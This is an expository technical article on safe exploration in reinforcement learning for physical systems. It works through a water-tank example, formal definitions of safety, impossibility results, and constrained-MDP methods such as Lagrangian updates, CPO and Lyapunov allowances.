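# Safety during learning in reinforcement learning for cyber-physical systems

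## Reinforcement learning on physical systems and what safety can mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and observing what follows. The program is called the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*, which scores the step. Interaction is often divided into *episodes*, which are runs with a start and an end, such as one drone flight or ten minutes of operating a pump. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy so that later episodes earn more reward.

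The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ giving the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the system got there. The agent looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total reward

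$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

If the agent knew $P$ and $r$, this would be a planning problem that needed no trial and error. It usually knows neither, so it has to *explore*, taking actions whose results it can't yet predict in order to learn what they do. It can also *exploit*, taking the action that looks best on the experience so far, but an agent that only exploits can settle on a mediocre policy and never learn that a better action was available. A common compromise is to exploit most of the time and occasionally pick an action at random. Random actions are an obvious hazard, but the review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that exploitation isn't guaranteed to be safe either, since the action that looks best on current knowledge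 may still be harmful.

### From games to machines

Many of reinforcement learning's best-known successes came in games, where a mistake does no real harm. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) trained one agent on the Atari game Seaquest, which restarts if the player's submarine doesn't surface before its oxygen runs out.

A cyber-physical system is a physical process controlled by software, such as a robot, a vehicle, or a water tank with a computer-operated valve. After a failure, somebody has to pick up the fallen robot or drain the tank and mop the floor before the system can restart, and the parts wear a little more each time. Some errors make a restart impossible. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where exceeding the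 limit once can damage the hardware irreversibly. The arm could also injure people within reach.

Where a faithful simulator exists, engineers can train a policy there and install it once it is finished, which mostly removes the problem of safety during learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) argues that such simulators are rare for robots and road vehicles, because the physics is complex and data on the specific task are scarce. A policy trained in an imperfect simulator still needs tuning on the real machine, where errors have physical consequences. The paper also assumes that an episode, once begun, must run to its end, so the agent can't escape a violation by stopping just before it. That assumption seems right for most machines, since stopping can itself be unsafe: a drone falls if its motors are cut in mid-air.

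### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues describe a system small enough to work through by hand. A hot water tank can hold 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres enter every second while the inflow valve is open, and none enter while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, which the agent cannot control. To limit wear, the controller must wait at least three seconds after opening or closing the valve before changing it again. The tank must never overflow or run dry.

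A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on how full the tank is. The agent is not given this relationship and must learn to operate the valve in a way that uses little energy. Its reward is higher when energy use is lower.

As an MDP, the tank has two actions, open and close. Its state must include the water level, the position of the valve, and the time since the valve last switched. Without that time, the model would not be Markov, because whether the valve may move now depends on when it last switched.

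The engineers know the limits on the flows and the rule for the valve, which are exactly what safety depends on. They do not know the energy curve, which the agent must discover, but it affects only performance. The level cannot fall while the valve is open, because at least 1 litre a second comes in and at most 1 goes out, and it cannot rise while the valve is closed. The controller can therefore always prevent either hazard if it acts early enough. In many real machines, safety depends partly on things the engineers do not know, and a remedy may not always exist.

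### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

A reinforcement learning agent can have many accidents before it learns a safe policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* includes a simulation in which an agent steers a delivery drone through a grid of buildings while a second drone tries to collide with it. An unprotected agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, and it ended with about the same reward as an agent that had a separate component blocking its unsafe actions from the start. Comparing only the final policies would therefore miss that the unprotected agent crashed repeatedly during training while the protected agent never did.

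*Safety during learning* means meeting the requirement in every training episode. Yang and colleagues distinguish safe exploration from safe reinforcement learning in general by requiring every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the final one. A method called "safe" may not meet this standard. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for learning under constraints ensure safety only once they have converged, and may break the constraints before then.

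### Four requirements

Even with "during learning" settled, "safe" can stand for at least four different requirements.

A violation is an event in which the system breaks its safety requirement, and *zero violation* means that none may occur at any time step of any episode. For the tank, the level must always stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) associates constraints that must hold at every step with extremely safety-critical uses such as planetary exploration and healthcare. The torque limit also belongs here, because exceeding it once may damage the system beyond repair.

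*Bounded failure probability.* Violations may occur, but the chance of one over a stated horizon must stay below a threshold $\delta$. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

$$\Pr\big(s_t \in C \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

with $C$ the set of safe states and $T$ the horizon. The horizon matters as much as the threshold. A failure probability of one in a thousand per episode sounds small, but over a thousand independent episodes it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure. Stretch the horizon to infinity and any fixed risk per episode becomes a certainty, which is why a bound of this kind means nothing until somebody says how long it covers.

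The phrase "with high probability" has two uses here, which causes some confusion. Mestres and colleagues prove that their training procedure keeps every policy close to the constraint with a certain confidence, which drops as the number of policy updates grows. The small probability that this guarantee fails is separate from the $\delta$ that the requirement tolerates even when the guarantee holds.

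*Expected-cost budget.* Each step carries a cost $c(s,a)$ alongside its reward, and the policy's expected total cost over an episode must not exceed a budget $d$:

$$J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

An MDP with such a constraint is a *constrained MDP*. Vignola and colleagues apply the constraint to the policy used in every training episode, so it must hold during learning.

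Expected cost is an average, so a policy can satisfy a limit on it and still exceed that limit in individual episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with a toy problem in which one action earns a unit of reward but causes a unit of damage, and the other ends the game. Under an expected-damage budget of $c$, the optimal policy takes the damaging action with probability $c/(1+c)$ each time. With a budget of 5, a sixth of episodes have no damage, and about another sixth have 10 units or more, at least twice the budget.

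A budget on expected cost can also limit the failure probability, but a low failure probability doesn't guarantee that the budget is met. Suppose the cost is 1 for each second the tank spends overflowing or dry. The probability of any violation in an episode can't be larger than the expected number of such seconds, so a budget of 0.05 keeps the failure probability at or below 5%. But a policy that fails for sixty seconds in one episode out of a hundred has a failure probability of only 1% and an expected cost of 0.6, which is well over that budget. Mestres and colleagues note more generally that a budget with a suitably chosen cost can imply the probability requirement, but that the two are not equivalent.

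*Sublinear total violation.* The agent may exceed the budget while it learns, so long as the accumulated excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes $K$. Writing $\pi_k$ for the policy in episode $k$ and $[x]_+$ for the larger of $x$ and 0,

$$V_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[J_c(\pi_k) - d\big]_+ \quad \text{with} \quad \frac{V_K}{K} \to 0.$$

The plus sign prevents an episode well under budget from offsetting one well over it, which matters in physical systems because later caution can't undo damage such as a car crash. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) call this offsetting "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) give the extreme case in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, where a learner that alternates between overcautious and unsafe policies can have a total violation of zero, if calculated without the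 plus sign, while being unsafe every second episode.

With the plus sign in place, the share of episodes whose policy exceeds the budget by more than any fixed amount shrinks towards zero, though possibly slowly. The bound that Müller and colleagues prove for their algorithm grows as $K^{0.93}$, so (leaving out logarithmic factors) a thousandfold increase in the number of episodes cuts the guaranteed average excess by a factor of about 1.6. The algorithm did better than this in their experiments. The requirement is attractive because a learner can meet it without prior knowledge of the system. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) pursues it for an agent that starts without knowing the transition probabilities or the distribution of costs.

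### One training record

As an invented example, suppose an agent trains on the water tank for 2,000 episodes of ten minutes each, using four policies in turn. The cost is 1 for each second the tank overflows or is dry. The operator sets a failure threshold of 5% per episode and a cost budget of 1 second per episode.

| Policy | Episodes | Episodes with a violation | Share | Total seconds in violation | Average cost per episode |
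|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–100 | 20 | 20% | 300 | 3.0 |
| B | 101–400 | 30 | 10% | 90 | 0.3 |
| C | 401–500 | 1 | 1% | 150 | 1.5 |
| D | 501–2,000 | 15 | 1% | 30 | 0.02 |

We treat the observed shares and averages as each policy's true probabilities and expectations. A real record would give only estimates of them, and the estimate of policy C's cost would be very poor because it would rest on a single accident.

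The first overflow permanently breaks the zero-violation requirement. The failure probability is too high under A and B and acceptable under C and D, while the expected cost is too high under A and C and acceptable under B and D. Meeting one of these two limits therefore does not guarantee meeting the other. B, which has frequent short overflows, passes on cost but fails on probability, while C, with one long flood, does the reverse.

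The total excess over budget is 200 seconds under A (100 episodes at 2 seconds over), 50 under C, and zero under B and D. The average is 0.5 seconds per episode after 500 episodes and 0.125 after 2,000. If the agent keeps policy D, the average approaches zero, so the record passes the sublinear test. If under-budget episodes could offset the others, the total would already have been negative after episode 400, because the slack under B (210 seconds) exceeds the excess under A.

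Violation can be sublinear even if accidents never become rarer. Policy D has an accident in one episode out of every hundred and will continue at that rate for as long as the tank operates, so its total number of accidents grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Only the excess over the budget has stopped growing, because D's accidents fit inside the budget. With a budget of zero, the same record would not meet the sublinear criterion.

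### Unsafe states and dangerous states

All four requirements count violations when they occur, but a controller must act earlier to prevent them. An *unsafe* state is itself a violation, such as the tank being at 100 litres or at zero. A *dangerous* state is not yet a violation, but nothing the agent does can guarantee that it avoids one. A car heading for a cliff enters a dangerous state when full braking may no longer stop it before the edge.

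Suppose the tank contains 97 litres and its valve opened one second ago. The valve has to stay open for two more seconds, which can add up to 4 litres. If nobody is drawing water, the tank may overflow, and the agent can do nothing to prevent it. The tank may also not overflow, if the inflow is low and somebody is running a bath. The state is still dangerous, because "dangerous" means that the agent cannot rule out an overflow. With the valve closed, the same 97 litres is safe, since a closed valve cannot raise the level and the agent only has to keep it closed.

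The *winning region* is the set of states from which the agent can avoid every unsafe state forever, whatever the environment does. The name comes from game theory, because the problem is treated as a game against the environment. For the tank, simple arithmetic gives the rules for staying in this region. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow, which can add up to 6 litres, so the agent must not open it when the tank holds more than 93 litres (counting in whole litres). Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can leave, so the agent must not close it when the tank holds less than 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues get the same limits from an algorithm that solves the game on a simplified model of the tank, and the algorithm is needed when a system is too complicated for simple arithmetic.

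Whether a state is dangerous depends on the flow limits, which the agent can't infer from the current water level. A learner that reacts only to violations treats 97 litres as safe. The agent must either be told that a flow of 2 litres a second is possible or discover it, and the direct way to discover it is to let the water overflow.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists use "safety" in a technical sense that predates this field. A *safety property* rules out something bad, and a *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both precisely in *Defining Liveness*. A run of a system that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation from there can repair it. However badly a run has gone so far, some continuation would still satisfy a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every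 property of runs is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "fill the tank to 60 litres without overflowing on the way" combines never overflowing, which is safety, with eventually reaching 60 litres, which is liveness.

"The drone reaches its target" is a liveness property, but adding "within 30 minutes" makes it a safety property, because a violation can be observed once the 30 minutes have passed. The rule that the valve hold its setting for three seconds is also a safety property, although it concerns a sequence of actions rather than a single state of the water.

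For a safety property, a device that blocks unsafe actions can wait until the last moment when intervening still helps. A liveness property has no such moment, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have satisfied the property by itself a little later. Methods for safety during learning therefore mostly deal with safety properties, or with liveness goals turned into safety properties by adding a deadline.

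Zero violation is the only one of the four requirements that is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense. Their definition applies to single runs, and no single run can violate a bound on a probability or an average. An operator who sees one flood cannot tell whether the system exceeds a 5% limit or the flood is one that the limit allows.

Doing nothing can be unsafe in a physical system, because the process continues whether or not the controller acts. The old joke solution to all safety properties, repeated in the newsletter Computer Things, is a system that never does anything bad because it does nothing, and it doesn't work for the tank. At 50 litres, the tank can run dry in 50 seconds if the valve stays closed, or overflow in 25 seconds if it stays open. An agent that stops acting when its estimates are uncertain still affects the tank, so it needs a way to determine which action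 is safe.

### Where the methods start

The methods differ most in what they need at the start. Constrained reinforcement learning needs a cost signal and a budget, and little else if some early violations of the budget are acceptable. Shields, which block or replace unsafe actions, use a simplified model of the system; some versions add transition probabilities, and others build the model from data during training. Safety filters serve the same purpose for continuous motion, and need equations of the dynamics and bounds on the disturbances. Methods of cautious expansion start from a policy already known to be safe and assume that the system behaves similarly in similar states. None of these methods can avoid all violations without prior knowledge because, as Müller and colleagues note, an agent that starts with none cannot know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it.

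## Why trial and error alone cannot guarantee safety

An agent can find out what an action does by trying it or by inferring the result from other actions it has tried. The inference needs a premise that connects them, such as "the valve works the same way at 90 litres as at 50". Without such a premise, any record of past actions is compatible with any result for a new one. In a physical system, some untried actions cause safety violations. An agent with no prior knowledge can therefore either take an untried action and risk a violation, or avoid it forever and give up any reward it would have brought.

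A short proof shows that even a careful agent cannot keep the risk very small and still eventually learn by trial and error alone.

### Two tanks with the same history

Suppose the water tank's controller has an extra button marked "boost", and the agent doesn't know what it does. In tank A, the button switches on a more efficient heater. The best policy presses it in every episode, and any episode without a press yields at least $D$ less reward. (We assume deterministic rewards to keep the algebra short.) In tank B, which is otherwise identical, the button jams the inflow valve open and the tank overflows.

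If the same learner runs on both tanks with the same random numbers and water flows, it receives the same observations in both until the first press, so it takes the same actions. The first press therefore happens at the same moment in both tanks, or never happens in either.

To keep the probability of an overflow during training at or below $\delta$, the learner must have at most that probability of ever pressing the button in tank B. It then has the same probability in tank A. So with probability at least $1-\delta$ it goes through all $K$ episodes in tank A without touching the button, and its expected loss is at least

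$$(1-\delta)\,D\,K.$$

Over 2,000 episodes with $\delta$ at 5%, that comes to $1{,}900\,D$. A learner's *regret* is the total reward it misses compared with the best policy. Theorists usually count a learner as successful if its regret is sublinear, meaning that the average loss per episode goes to zero. Here the regret grows in proportion to $K$, so longer training doesn't help. A better algorithm doesn't help either, because the data don't contain the information it would need.

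The bound depends on $\delta$ covering the whole of training. If the operator instead allows a 5% failure probability in each episode, the agent can press the button with probability 5% each time and will learn what the button does after 20 episodes on average. This looser requirement makes learning possible, but in tank B it does so by allowing the agent to cause one flood.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent must choose without knowing which is which and without a safe fallback. The paper groups the known approaches into assuming that all errors are recoverable, giving the agent prior knowledge, and letting it ask for help. The paper's own agent can ask a mentor what to do, and its regret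 relative to the mentor and its number of questions both provably grow sublinearly, provided that it can transfer what it learns between similar states. Such help is much like prior knowledge supplied during learning, since someone must still know the right action before the agent acts.

An agent that accepts the risk and tries everything has no guarantee of safety either. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that eventually perform optimally in every environment with computable probabilities. They prove that if the environment never resets and offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, any given event either happens to the agent or becomes permanently inaccessible to it. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they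 call incapacitated. "Optimal" here means doing as well as possible from wherever the agent has ended up, so a destroyed agent can still count as optimal. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake, but this assumption fails for a robot arm that can snap a joint.

### Published impossibility results

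Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, prove a more general result. In each round, their learner picks an action $a$, suffers a loss and receives a noisy measurement of a constraint function $f^*(a)$. The action is safe if $f^*(a) \le 0$. The learner is given a class of functions that contains $f^*$, but not $f^*$ itself, and must, with high probability, take only safe actions. They note that learning is impossible unless the learner also starts with some actions that are safe under every function in the class, because otherwise it has no permissible first action.

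Even a safe starting action may not be enough. In one example, the constraint is $f \cdot a \le 0$ with unknown $f$, and the only starting action is $a = 0$. The product is then zero whatever $f$ is, so the measurement gives no information about $f$ and the learner has to keep choosing $a = 0$ forever. Similarly, an agent that keeps the tank's inflow valve closed never learns how fast water flows in when the valve is open.

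Their lower bound concerns a set of safe actions that the learner cannot expand. Even if the learner knows $f^*$ exactly on this set, each action outside it is unsafe under some function that still fits what the learner knows. If the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by $c$, any learner that stays safe with high probability has regret of at least $cT$ after $T$ rounds. This is the two-tank bound up to the factor $1-\delta$, and the function that still fits corresponds to tank B.

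A further theorem gives conditions under which such a trap must exist. It assumes a fixed loss and a constraint class simple enough to learn from data, so the obstacle is that the informative actions are off limits, not that $f^*$ is hard to estimate. The setting has no states, and Sridharan and Yoo leave reinforcement learning to future work. This hardly limits the negative result, because a problem without states is an MDP with a single state, and a method that worked for every MDP would have to work there too.

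Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, make the matching statement for constrained MDPs and credit it to Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*. Without further assumptions, a learner that with high probability keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode cannot have sublinear regret. An expected-cost budget is a weaker requirement than zero violation, so the difficulty remains even when some violations are allowed.

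Stradi and colleagues then work out how much information the learner needs. Their learner is given the states and actions but not the transition probabilities, and it observes costs only along the path it takes. The costs are random draws from a fixed distribution.

- If some policy meets the budget, the total excess over the budget can be sublinear.
- If some policy meets the budget with room to spare, but the learner doesn't know which, the total excess can stay below a constant however long training lasts.
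- If the learner knows such a policy and its costs from the start, it can stay within the budget in every episode with high probability.

If the total excess over $T$ episodes grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$, the regret bound provably has to depend on the size of the margin.

For continuous systems, Vignola and colleagues call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed", because no policy can be certified as safe if the dynamics could be anything. They assume a rough model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays under the safety limit, with a margin, for every system within that bound. The model can come from old data or a simulator, but someone has to supply the error bound.

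### Penalties and early stopping

A common first approach is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever a violation occurs. *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) argues that the agent receives this penalty only after it has experienced the danger, and that an agent that stopped committing violations would also stop receiving the signal that marks the danger. In the paper's tests, standard algorithms with a cost limit of zero still had violations after converging. The proposed method uses a "safety index", a function that rises before a violation, for example as an obstacle gets closer and the gap closes faster. This method reached zero violations, but only after convergence, and the designer has to choose the form of the index.

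A learner can also get a higher return by accepting a finite penalty than by avoiding it. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated robot to cross a five-metre-square room with an obstacle in the middle. At each step, the robot lost reward equal to its distance from the goal. It gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for a collision, which ended the episode. After 50,000 episodes, the robot reached the goal in only 49 of 100 test runs. The rewards may partly explain this. With the discount factor of 0.99, forty steps spent four metres from the goal reduce the return by about 132, so a robot that hasn't yet found the goal loses less by driving into a wall at once.

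Castellano and colleagues give their second agent a penalty of minus infinity for damage, which no reward can outweigh. Once an action in a given state leads to damage, the agent never takes that action in that state again. But it starts with no information and assumes every action is safe, so they accept that unsafe events during training are unavoidable. An agent that started by assuming every untried action was unsafe would avoid these accidents, but it would never press the button in tank A.

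Ending the episode early has the same timing problem. The robot's episodes ended at the collision, which was too late. Stopping sooner requires knowing which states are dangerous, which for the tank means knowing the flow limits. Restarting afterwards also works only if the damage is reversible.

### Relying on smoothness

Most machines respond similarly in similar states, and an agent can use this to judge an action before taking it. But this is prior knowledge, and the agent must also know *how* similar the responses are. Suppose it knows only that the open valve fills the tank at some finite rate. That rate could be 2 litres a second or 20. With 80 litres already in the tank, opening the valve for three seconds is harmless at the first rate and causes a flood at the second.

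Knowing the degree of smoothness isn't always enough. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, learning only from the mentor's answers. Copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of catastrophe of at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations. They prove that if the share of situations in which the agent asks shrinks to zero, its probability of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one.

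The proof places the situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides it into $n$ equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent choose in any other section. Smoothness limits the risk from a wrong choice to at most $L/2n$. Suppose $L = 1$, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. The worst mistake carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, and the average mistake half that. But the questions cover at most 10% of the sections, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of the rest. After about 450,000 mistakes, its chance of having avoided catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

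Smoothness limits the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that the agent can succeed if it also knows in advance a class of limited complexity that contains the mentor's policy.

### Zero violations from a few samples

Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, seem to have a counterexample. They study a system

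$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is the state, $\dot{x}$ its rate of change and $u$ the control input. The function $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, and the controller knows nothing about it except that it is well behaved. The function $g$ describes the effect of the input. They prove that no controller can guarantee zero violations from one observation of the state, even if it knows $g$. With an arbitrarily short stretch of recent history, their controller can, and a learning agent can train with it in place.

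The method is neat. From the recent history, the controller measures the current velocity, $v = f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{last}}$. If it changes the input from $u_{\text{last}}$ to $u$, the velocity becomes

$$v + g(x)\,(u - u_{\text{last}}),$$

and $f$ has dropped out. Near the edge of the safe region, the controller picks an input that turns the velocity inwards.

It does not need $f$, because it can measure the effect of $f$ before any damage occurs, but it does need a formula for the safe region, the directions in which the inputs push the state, and bounds on how strongly they push. The inputs together must be able to push the state in every direction. The controller must also measure velocity without noise and react instantly. The reinforcement learning version observes the state at intervals, so its guarantee holds only in the limit as the interval between observations shrinks to zero.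 All the tests were simulations.

The theorem's guarantee probably depends mainly on the controller's ability to push the system in every direction, which removes dangerous states. A controller that can instantly reverse the system's velocity can keep it safe if it starts in any safe state. The theorem doesn't cover a car, whose brakes change its position only by changing its speed, or the tank, whose valve can't always move. It also doesn't contradict the two-tank argument, because it assumes that the controller knows the direction and approximate strength of every input, and so already knows what the boost button does.

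### How many violations learning takes

A learner without prior knowledge may need only a few violations. Castellano and colleagues begin with a set of machines, some of them unsafe. Each use of an unsafe machine $a$ causes damage with probability $\mu_a$. The learner discards a machine the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a harmless one, and it uses each unsafe one at most $1/\mu_a$ times on average. The total number of uses of unsafe machines, which they call the *exposure*, is therefore at most $\sum_a 1/\mu_a$ on average. With three unsafe machines that fail 50%, 10% and 1% of the time, this bound is $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ uses, with at most three accidents.

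The 112 is an upper bound. But three accidents are also the minimum for any learner that must identify every unsafe machine and never label a harmless one unsafe, because any record without damage could have come from a harmless machine.

Learning which machines are unsafe takes more uses and more accidents when the safety requirement tolerates some failures. If the requirement allows machines to fail up to 10% of the time, one failure is only weak evidence that a machine is unsafe. Suppose the learner must discard every machine that fails more than 10% of the time, and is allowed a 5% chance of wrongly discarding a machine that fails 5% of the time or less. The bound is then about 146 uses for each unsafe machine, which means about 15 accidents if the machine fails just over 10% of the time.

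For an MDP with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, their bound on the expected exposure is

$$(\ell+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\ln\big(|S||A|+1\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the damage, and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. Counting in whole litres, the tank has about 600 states and two actions. With a delay of three steps and $\rho = 1/4$, the bound is about 136,000 unsafe steps.

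The bound has been described as loose, and most unsafe steps aren't accidents. The learner never repeats an action in a state where it has caused damage, so it can have at most one accident for each combination of state and action that can cause damage immediately. The tank has fewer than twenty such combinations, if the hardware enforces the waiting time between valve changes. But the algorithm behind the bound must be able to try any action from any state, which on a real tank means setting the water level and valve by hand before each step. It also learns about each state separately, so measuring the level in tenths of a litre increases the number of possible accidents about tenfold, and for a continuous level the bound is infinite.

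## Limits on expected cost: constrained reinforcement learning

In a constrained MDP, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a budget:

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The designer decides what to count as cost, such as seconds of overflow or valve movements, and can give each cost its own budget. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls a limit on expected total cost the most widely adopted formulation in safe reinforcement learning.

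For a small system with known transition probabilities, Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to turn the problem into a linear program, whose variables $x(s,a)$ measure how often a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these variables, and standard software finds the best values. The transition probabilities are unknown during learning, so most algorithms use other methods.

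### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method charges the agent a price $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of cost above the budget and refunds it for each unit below:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

The policy that maximizes the minimum of $L$ over $\lambda \ge 0$ solves the constrained problem. If a policy is over budget, $L$ falls to minus infinity as $\lambda$ grows. If it is within budget, the minimum is $J(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$.

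The method reverses the order. It sets a price first, finds the best policy for it, and then searches for the price that minimises

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi, \lambda).$$

In a constrained MDP, the reversal leaves the optimal value unchanged, provided that some policy stays strictly under budget. At a fixed price, finding the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r - \lambda c$. The slope of $g$ is $d - J_c(\pi)$, so a gradient step downhill with step size $\eta$ gives the update

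$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

Suppose the tank's agent can choose between two policies. The risky one saves energy by keeping the tank nearly full. It earns a reward of 100 per round, but the tank overflows for 75 seconds. The careful one earns 50, and the tank overflows for 20 seconds. The budget is 25 seconds and $\eta$ is 0.01. The risky policy is better when $100 - 75\lambda > 50 - 20\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ is below $10/11$ (about 0.909).

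| Round | Price before | Policy | Cost | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | risky | 75 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | risky | 75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | careful | 20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.95 | careful | 20 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | risky | 75 | 1.40 |
| 6–15 | 1.40 down to 0.95 | careful | 20 | 1.35 down to 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.90 | risky | 75 | 1.40 |

From round 5 on, the agent takes the risky policy once in every 11 rounds. The average cost over a cycle is $(75 + 10 \times 20)/11 = 25$, which is exactly the budget. The average reward is about 54.5, the highest the budget allows. The optimal policy for the constrained MDP achieves the same averages by picking the risky behaviour at random with probability $1/11$. But one round in 11 continues indefinitely to cost three times the budget. If under-budget rounds can't offset the others, the total excess grows by 50 seconds per cycle and so isn't sublinear.

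Changing the settings doesn't remove the problem. With $\eta$ at 0.001, the Lagrange multiplier rises so slowly that the agent takes the risky policy in each of the first 19 rounds. Starting with a high multiplier postpones the first violation but lowers reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried a starting value of 1,000 on simple simulated robots, which kept them within the cost limit but could substantially reduce their reward. They also point out that the right multiplier changes as the agent learns new skills. A simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350, and then its cost jumped faster than the multiplier could adjust.

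Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, attribute the oscillations and long violations common in Lagrangian training to this lag. Their algorithm adds a term to the Lagrange multiplier as soon as the estimated cost exceeds the limit, and makes the term larger where changes to the policy have little effect on cost. This brings the agent back to the limit faster. Because the added term is zero until the estimate exceeds the limit, it shortens violations but can't prevent the first one.

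### Small steps from a safe policy

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay near the budget. Their method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), changes the policy in small steps. If the old and new policies choose similar actions, they visit similar states, so data from the old policy can predict the cost of the new one. Each update maximises the predicted reward while keeping the predicted cost no greater than $d$ and the average difference between the two policies' action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, no greater than a small number $\delta$.

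The prediction ignores the change in which states the agent visits. Their theorem bounds the resulting error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the last term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the bound allows a cost of 165 against a budget of 25. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the theorem is a weak safety guarantee. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps every policy within budget if the first one is. They don't use it because its steps are too small to be practical when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

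The practical algorithm weakens the guarantee further because it uses linear approximations of the predicted reward and cost and estimates everything from a sample of episodes. It checks each update against the limits before accepting it, but the check uses the same sampled estimates, so an unlucky sample can lead it to accept an update that violates the limits. If the policy goes so far over the cost limit that no small step can fix it, the algorithm temporarily ignores reward and only reduces cost. In the 2017 simulations, CPO's cost stayed close to the limit throughout training, while the Lagrangian method's did not.

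### An allowance for each state

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split the budget for a whole episode into a limit for each decision. A Lyapunov function, in control theory, is a quantity like energy that a stable system never increases. Here it is an allowance $L(s)$, the expected cost that the agent may still incur from state $s$ onwards. The allowance at the start must be at most $d$, and in every state the policy must satisfy

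$$c(s) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[L(s')\big] \le L(s).$$

The current cost plus the expected allowance in the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Summing these inequalities along an episode shows that the expected total cost is at most $L(s_0)$, which is at most $d$.

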